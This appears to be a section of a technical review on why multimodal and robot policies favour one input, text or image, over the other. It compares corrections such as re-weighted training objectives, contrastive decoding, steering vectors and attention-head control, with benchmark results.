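Robot policies often do what the scene suggests when the instruction conflicts with it, as Xie and Alanwar found when they swapped the instructions. Many developers build these policies by training a pretrained vision-language model further on demonstrations. If a pretrained language model made text dominate, the policies should follow the instruction instead.

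*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tested ten policies on altered versions of the LIBERO tasks. Rewording the instructions lowered success by about 25 points on average, less than most other changes, such as moving the camera. For OpenVLA-OFT, even removing the instruction made little difference on one set of tasks. When the instruction changed from "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", success fell almost to zero, and the policies still tended to go for the soup.

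Rewording instructions should have little effect on a policy that ignores them, which makes newer scores on the same benchmark harder to interpret. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2% success when the wording changes, the highest in its comparison. That could reflect better understanding of language or simply less use of it, and distinguishing the two requires a test that changes the task.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, made such a test, LIBERO-CF. It keeps the familiar scenes but asks for tasks that the policy did not practise in them. They also ran the original tasks without any instruction. The table shows the share of attempts in which each policy completed a task (in %):

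| Policy | Original task, with instruction | Original task, no instruction | New instruction: does the new task | New instruction: does the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

A policy that fails a new task hasn't necessarily ignored the instruction, since it may lack the skill. The last column is better evidence, because it shows the policies completing the task they had practised in that scene instead of the new one. When the researchers removed the practised task's object from one set of scenes, average success on the new tasks doubled from 20% to 40%. Some of the failures therefore came from the policies being drawn to the familiar object rather than from a lack of skill.

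The results without instructions fit the data account closely. OpenVLA-OFT completed 98% of the tasks in the part of LIBERO where each scene shows which task to do, but only 10% in the part where the same scene allows ten tasks. A policy that always did the same task there would also score 10%.

Other training data has the same weakness. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy given only camera images in training averaged 44.6% success across 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that was also given instructions. Because the instructions improve performance so little, training does little to make a policy use them.

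The test proposed earlier was to train a vision-language model on data where the picture is the easier cue. Training a robot policy comes close to this, and the policies learned to neglect the text. Pretraining on language is therefore not enough to make language dominate after later training. Such pretraining may still matter in models that write their answers, since the robot policies produce movements instead of words.

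Fang, Feng and colleagues also point out that a policy may receive dozens of language tokens but hundreds or thousands of visual ones. This imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary vision-language models also receive many visual tokens and often favour the text.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, tested the data explanation by changing only the training text. They studied instructions about how to do a task, such as where to grip an object. When a policy failed, they let it try again with either a written correction or one that gave the opposite advice. Three general-purpose policies succeeded in 12.8% of attempts with the right advice and 11.8% with the reversed advice, so the content of the advice made almost no difference.

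In standard robot data, one instruction covers a whole demonstration, even though the robot's movements change from moment to moment. Park and colleagues kept the demonstrations the same but added descriptions of the movements in each part. After training on these descriptions, policies from five model families moved in the direction given by a correction in about 84% of attempts. The original policies did so in about 53%, compared with 50% by chance. Training them further on the original instructions, with the same training budget, left the figure at about 53%, so the new text caused the improvement.

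This is direct evidence that the training data affects whether a policy uses language. But moving in the right direction did not consistently lead to more completed tasks. In a harder test, where success depended on following instructions such as taking a specified path around a transparent barrier, the policies also failed to follow them reliably.

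## What corrections achieve and what they show

Researchers have tried to correct these errors by changing a model's training objective, training data, word selection method or internal activations. Each correction also tests an explanation for the errors, because it should help only if it changes something that contributes to them.

### Changing the training objective

If shortcuts come from data and joint training, a different objective should weaken them even when the data and the network stay the same.

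Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt at correction with *RUBi*, a method for visual question answering. During training, they added a branch that receives only the question, and multiplied the main model's answer scores by the branch's output. When the question alone points to the right answer, the branch shifts the combined scores towards it, so the loss is small and the example changes the main model little. When the question points to a wrong answer, the loss grows and the example changes the main model more. They removed the branch after training.

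VQA-CP is the obvious test for such a method, but a model can score higher on it just by giving the common training answers less often, without using the photographs any better. A related approach has had mixed results on videos. When Wang and colleagues re-weighted the conflicting clips in their fusion model's training, accuracy on conflicting test clips rose from 21.7% to 24.4% on CMU-MOSI but fell from 58.6% to 52.3% on CH-SIMSv2.

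Peng and colleagues proposed gradient balancing, or OGM-GE, in the same 2022 paper that analysed the shared error signal. At each training step, OGM-GE compares how well each input's half of the network predicts the right answer, then shrinks the updates to the encoder whose half predicts better. It also adds random noise to the updates to help the network generalise. OGM-GE doesn't change the data, so if the slower encoder learns more, the faster one must have been limiting its learning.

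Equal progress isn't always the right goal, however. In CMU-MOSEI, language alone carries about nine tenths of the available information, so a model should learn much more from the words than from the other inputs. OGM-GE also needs a separate prediction from each input. A vision-language model doesn't provide these, because its language model processes words and visual tokens together in every layer.

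### Training each input as a separate judge

Wang and colleagues developed a newer method, Counterfactual-View Reliability learning (CoVeR), for their fusion model. CoVeR trains the model to predict the sentiment conveyed by the words, the voice and the face, each from that input alone. It then compares these predictions on each training clip and withholds the loss for the combined prediction if the voice or face clearly disagrees with the words.

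Suppose sentiment runs from −1 to 1 and the right answer for a sarcastic clip is −0.6. The words alone give 0.7 and the face alone gives −0.5. The model still learns from this clip what the words and the face each convey, but it gets no error signal for its combined answer.

On MR-Bench-H, CoVeR raised accuracy on clips with misleading words from 58.8% to 61.7%, a gain of about 18 of the 620 clips, and on clips with misleading faces from 93.1% to 93.6%. Always answering "negative" would do about as well on the clips with misleading words, so comparing the same model with and without the transcript is more informative. The original model got some clips with misleading words right from sound and video alone, but adding the transcript made it get 32.2% of those wrong. With CoVeR, 30.1% became wrong, so most of the shortcut remained.

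The gains were larger on some other datasets. On IEMOCAP, a set of acted conversations in which the face is an informative cue, accuracy on conflicting clips rose from 54.0% to 67.4%. On CH-SIMS, it rose from 38.7% to 47.7%. Of that 9-point gain, 2.6 points came from training the single-input predictions and 6.4 from withholding the joint loss.

This 6.4-point gain is surprising because CoVeR withholds the joint loss on conflicting clips, which should supply much of what a model learns about the face once the words explain the rest. But CoVeR gives the face its own training target, so what the model learns about the face no longer depends on the joint error. Wang and colleagues suggest that conflicting clips otherwise pull the shared parameters in opposite directions, towards one answer for the words and another for the combination. Both points support the view that joint training contributes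 to the shortcut. A drawback of withholding the joint loss is that the combined prediction is not trained to favour the more reliable input when the two conflict.

CoVeR's optional robust mode makes that decision by a fixed rule. If the voice or face clearly disagrees with the words, it overrides the combined prediction. On MR-Bench-H, this raised accuracy on clips with misleading words to 63.0% but lowered accuracy on clips with misleading faces to 84.8%. Compared with ordinary CoVeR, the model got about eight more clips right when the words were misleading and about 25 more wrong when the face was misleading. For the rule to improve overall accuracy, misleading words would have to be almost seven times as common as misleading faces. In the CMU-MOSEI training clips where the inputs disagreed, the words were right about ten times as often as they were wrong.

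The rule also causes errors when the inputs agree, because the model can misread a face. When Wang and colleagues applied it to the original fusion model on CH-SIMSv2, accuracy rose from 58.6% to 72.3% on the 73 conflicting clips but fell from 93.7% to 86.8% on the 457 agreeing clips. That is about 10 more correct answers on the conflicting clips and 32 more errors on the agreeing ones.

Each pass through the training data takes 5.7 times as long with CoVeR. Ordinary predictions take no extra time, but predictions in the robust mode take six times as long. CoVeR also needs labels for what each input conveys by itself, and its developers must know in advance which modality tends to dominate.

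### Mixing modalities within one example

If attention imbalance causes the problem, adding more text and pictures to the training data should not help as long as they stay in separate examples.

Wu, Kale and Raghunathan tested this by training Qwen2.5-VL on the same text and image tasks, presented either as separate examples or joined in pairs, with one of each type. A joined example contains a text instruction, an image with its own instruction, and a request to reply to both. The two parts don't have to contradict each other.

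Training on separate examples barely changed the imbalance. Training on joined examples reduced it by 34% and doubled the rate at which the model reported contradictions between text and images. In a similar experiment with English and Chinese instructions, joining them cut the imbalance to about a quarter.

Since the data were the same, this is good evidence that the way training combines inputs affects the imbalance, and that a pretrained language model doesn't make it permanent. The increase in reported contradictions is harder to interpret, because joined examples also teach a model to respond to every part of a prompt. The model may have just mentioned both sources more often, and the test again had no agreeing pairs to check for false alarms. On four harder visual benchmarks, scores rose by 1.2 to 4.4 points.

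### Fine-tuning on conflicts

A more direct approach is to train a model on conflicts. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give the true answer when an image of a passage supported a false answer. They also trained it on images paired with mismatched descriptions. They then repeated their test with two conflicting false passages, one as text and one as an image.

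They compared this with three other corrections. The first was a prompt asking the model to consider both sources. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The third was steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state, here to push it towards the text.

The table shows how often the model followed the image, as a percentage of the answers that followed either passage. These percentages are calculated from the published gaps. The starting figures vary between experiments.

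| Correction | Image first, before | Image first, after | Text first, before | Text first, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 15.5 | 41.2 | 86.9 | 72.8 |
| Fine-tuning on conflicts | 15.5 | 16.5 | 86.9 | 76.0 |
| DPO | 15.6 | 6.0 | 84.2 | 82.8 |
| Steering, strongest setting | 30.7 | 6.5 | 88.9 | 80.0 |

Fine-tuning helped almost exclusively when the text came first. When the image came first, the model still followed the text in about five out of six of these answers. DPO and steering pushed the model towards the text in both orders, so the difference between the orders grew. A push in one direction can't correct a model that favours the image in one order and the text in the other. A fixed preference for either modality doesn't easily explain these results.

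The prompt worked better than fine-tuning on this model but had the opposite effect on GPT-5.4. When the image came first, GPT-5.4 followed the image in 51% of these answers without the prompt and 86% with it.

Both passages were false, so an even split between them would not be a good result in itself. Lee, Yoon and Kim therefore also checked how often the fine-tuned model followed true and false passages shown as images. The model followed the false ones less often and the true ones slightly more often, so the training did not simply teach it to ignore images.

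Fine-tuning can also teach a model to follow either source on request. Li and colleagues trained the six models in *Seeing or Knowing?* on altered places and times. Afterward, the average share of items on which the models could both follow the picture and ignore it when asked rose from 14.7% to 52.7% across all the attributes tested.

### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the score of each possible next word. It runs the model once normally and once with an input that should make the error more likely, such as a distorted image. A score that stays high when the image is unreadable probably comes from the prior, so the method subtracts it:

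s(w) = (1 + α) × s_original(w) − α × s_distorted(w)

s_original(w) and s_distorted(w) are the scores of word w in the two runs, and α sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose that, with the original image, the answer supported by the image scores 2.0 and the answer favored by the prior scores 2.5, so the model gives the prior's answer. With a distorted image, the scores are 0.5 and 2.4. If α is 1, the corrected scores are 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 and 2 × 2.5 − 2.4 = 2.6, so the model now gives the image's answer.

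Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *CONCOR* that this works only if the distortion lowers the score of the image's answer by more than that of the prior's answer. In the example, the scores drop by 1.5 and 0.1. If the distorted image had instead given scores of 1.9 and 2.0, the corrected scores would be 2.1 and 3.0, and the wrong answer's lead would have grown from 0.5 to 0.9.

Much of the evidence for contrastive decoding came from POPE, the benchmark of yes/no questions about objects in pictures. Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that these gains do not come from better use of the picture. Half of the right answers in POPE are "yes". On one set of questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" 39.2% of the time. Contrastive decoding with distorted images raised this to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set, the method raised the share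 of "yes" answers from 54.0% to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

The distorted images made the model answer "no" more often, so subtracting those scores favoured "yes". Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt produced similar gains on POPE.

A second problem arises when a model picks its answer at random, in proportion to the probabilities it assigns. Contrastive decoding usually includes a filter that first removes unlikely words, and in tests with random choice, this filter alone accounted for nearly all of the gain. In one example from Yin and colleagues, the right answer, "no", had a probability of 91.2% and "yes" had 8.8%. A random choice would sometimes have picked "yes", but the filter removed it and so guaranteed the right answer.

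Chen and colleagues designed a test that avoids both problems. It asks which of five objects is in a photograph and uses the model's scores before any filtering. On 2,000 photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 71.1% without a correction. Four versions of contrastive decoding, which differ in what they change for the second run, gave these results:

| Change in the second run | Answers corrected | Answers made wrong | Accuracy, α = 1 (%) | Accuracy, α = 3 (%) |
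|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorts the image (VCD) | 62 | 100 | 69.2 | 63.3 |
| Adds a disruptive instruction (ICD) | 135 | 8 | 77.5 | 83.2 |
| Keeps only image tokens that get little attention (SID) | 288 | 81 | 81.5 | 77.2 |
| Alters visual tokens according to their attention (AvisC) | 255 | 15 | 83.1 | 87.2 |

Distorting the image did more harm than good, improving the right object's standing on only 41.6% of the questions, and a stronger correction increased the harm. The other versions produced real gains, so the criticism by Yin and colleagues doesn't apply to every kind of contrastive decoding. But some of these gains depend on the model. The disruptive instruction lowered the accuracy of a larger model, InstructBLIP-13B, from 21.8% to 12.8%.

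Where the subtraction works, it supports the view that a prior raises the score of the wrong answer. It also suggests that the model had already extracted the relevant evidence from the image, since the second run receives no better picture. However, these experiments used older models and ordinary photographs, so the prior is about which objects tend to appear together, not about facts that a picture contradicts. The method also requires an extra run of the model for every word.

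### Adding a vector to the internal state

Steering acts earlier, before the model has scored its possible answers. Zhang, Ma and colleagues asked each model the same questions twice, instructing it once to answer from the image and once to answer from the text. They averaged the difference between the internal states at the last position to get a steering vector. Adding this vector at one layer pushes the model towards the text, and subtracting it pushes the model towards the image.

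They scaled the vector to about the length of the internal state. A much shorter vector had no noticeable effect, and a much longer one made the model write repetitive, meaningless text.

On MC², Qwen2-VL-7B followed the image on 15.3% of items normally, 32.3% when instructed to, and 48.1% with the vector. Used to favor the text instead, the vector raised the share of items on which Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the text from 35.4% to 63.6%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, raising it to 61.1%.

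The gains were smaller on PhD, a benchmark that pairs questions about a picture with misleading text. Steering Qwen2-VL-7B towards the image raised its accuracy from 6.0% to just 18.4%.

Li and colleagues looked for a single direction that controls the choice between the image and the prior. If h is the internal state at the last position and u is a vector of length 1, they replace h with

h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu

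The second term removes the component of h along u, and the third sets that component to a fixed number, c. One value of c should make the model answer from the image and another from the prior, without any instruction in the prompt. The researchers learned u in their fine-tuned models and then used it in the original ones.

Setting c raised the share of items on which the original models could follow either source from 14.7% to 37.7%. A random direction gave 5.9%, so the effect depends on the learned direction, u. The image's answer must often have been available inside the model already, because changing one number could not otherwise have brought it out. This supports the view that many of these errors come from failing to use the evidence rather than failing to perceive it. But the researchers trained u to have this effect, so the result doesn't show that the model normally chooses along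 that direction.

Vankadaru and DuTell found that amplifying the heads that models already use to write the answer the image supports was less effective, restoring that answer for only 12% to 33% of overridden pictures.

Steering within the language model also can't restore details that the image encoder has lost. According to *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026), prompts can direct a model only towards cues that the visual tokens already represent. The paper's method adds 32 learned tokens to the image encoder, which change both how the encoder represents the picture and what the language model receives.

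Another drawback of a constant push is that it affects words unrelated to the picture. *Steer Where It Matters* (2026) proposes adjusting the strength for each word according to how much the model's prediction changes when the image is missing.

### Controlling attention heads

The method in *Beyond Modality Preference* changes only 30 of more than 1,000 attention heads. To find them, the researchers used activation patching on ten items whose image and text conflicted, inserting head outputs saved from runs with only the image or only the text. They chose the heads that most strongly moved the answer towards the image when patched with image-only output and towards the text when patched with text-only output.

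To make the model follow the image, they added up to 30 to these heads' raw attention scores for visual tokens and subtracted the same amount for the passage. This changes the attention weights drastically because they depend exponentially on the raw scores. In the most influential head, the image's weight relative to the passage is multiplied by e⁶⁰. Even in a head with a tenth of that influence, the factor is about 400. The selected heads therefore give the passage almost no weight, although the other heads can still use it.

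The researchers compared this with other corrections on MC². The table shows how often each model gave the image's answer (in %):

| Model | No correction | Contrastive decoding | Prompt | Steering vector | Attention heads | Image alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.3 | 53.5 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 79.5 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.7 | 45.4 | 48.8 | 51.8 | 59.8 | 84.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 33.5 | 48.1 | 38.8 | 43.7 | 61.0 | 86.8 |
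| InternVL3-8B | 30.1 | 42.4 | 41.9 | 29.9 | 51.7 | 82.5 |

Controlling the attention heads worked best for all four models. The choice of heads mattered, since changing 30 random heads in Qwen3-VL-8B had almost no effect.

A correction can appear to work when it doesn't. With the steering vector, InternVL3-8B gave the image's answer no more often than before, but it gave the text's answer on only 15.0% of items, down from 56.8%. More than half of its answers now matched neither source. If those answers are excluded, the image's share rises from 35% to 67%.

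Steering the models towards the text was easier than steering them towards the image. With the attention heads set to favour the passage, the models gave the text's answer on 81% to 87% of items, close to their results with the text alone. Three of the four models, when steered towards the image, recovered at most about half of the difference between their uncorrected score and their score with the image alone. This fits the view that text gives a model stronger evidence than an image does, or at least evidence that is easier to use.

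The gains were also smaller on PhD. On questions with conflicting text, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 64.4% without a correction, 70.2% with control of its attention heads, and 69.1% when allowed to reason before answering.

If someone already knows that the image is right, deleting the passage is simpler and works better. The researchers acknowledge this but point out that a passage helps when it agrees with the image, raising Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 85.4% to 94.5%. They therefore also tested a version that compares the model's predictions from each source alone and steers more strongly when those predictions differ. This version kept most of the benefit of agreeing passages but requires extra model runs. It can detect a conflict, but a person still has to specify which source to trust.

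### What a correct policy would need to know

A correction that always favours the image makes the model wrong whenever the image should not decide the answer. Suppose the model is shown a blue strawberry and asked what colour strawberries usually are. If "blue" scores 2.0 and "red" scores 2.5, the model correctly answers "red". If the scores with a distorted picture are 0.5 and 2.4, contrastive decoding changes the answer to "blue". In the earlier example, the same numbers led to the same change, but there it corrected an error. The formula does not depend on whether the question is about this strawberry or strawberries in general.

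A correct policy would therefore need to account for what the question is about and whether the two sources describe the same thing.

If both sources are relevant, the policy needs to know how often each is right in similar cases. Suppose there are two possible answers, equally likely at first, and the sources make independent errors. If the text is right with probability p_T and the model's reading of the image is right with probability p_I, the log-odds in favour of the text's answer are

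log [p_T / (1 − p_T)] − log [p_I / (1 − p_I)]

If captions are right 90% of the time and the model reads pictures correctly 80% of the time, the caption is right in 69% of the cases where the two disagree. A model that always followed the image would therefore usually be wrong in those cases. If the pictures are clearer and the model reads 98% of them correctly, the caption is right in only 16% of the disagreements.

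The evidence strengths that Barua and colleagues measured can't supply these probabilities, because they measure a source's influence, not its accuracy. A model may be able to estimate an image's reliability from blur or poor lighting, but a false caption can be as clear and fluent as a true one. To judge a caption, the model would need to know where it came from or how accurate that source has been.

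Knowing how reliable each source is won't always show which one to follow. If the caption and the model's reading of the picture are each right 90% of the time, they are equally likely to be right when they disagree. The most useful response is then to report the contradiction. Wu, Kale and Raghunathan measured how often a model did this after their training, whereas tests of steering usually measure only which source the model follows.
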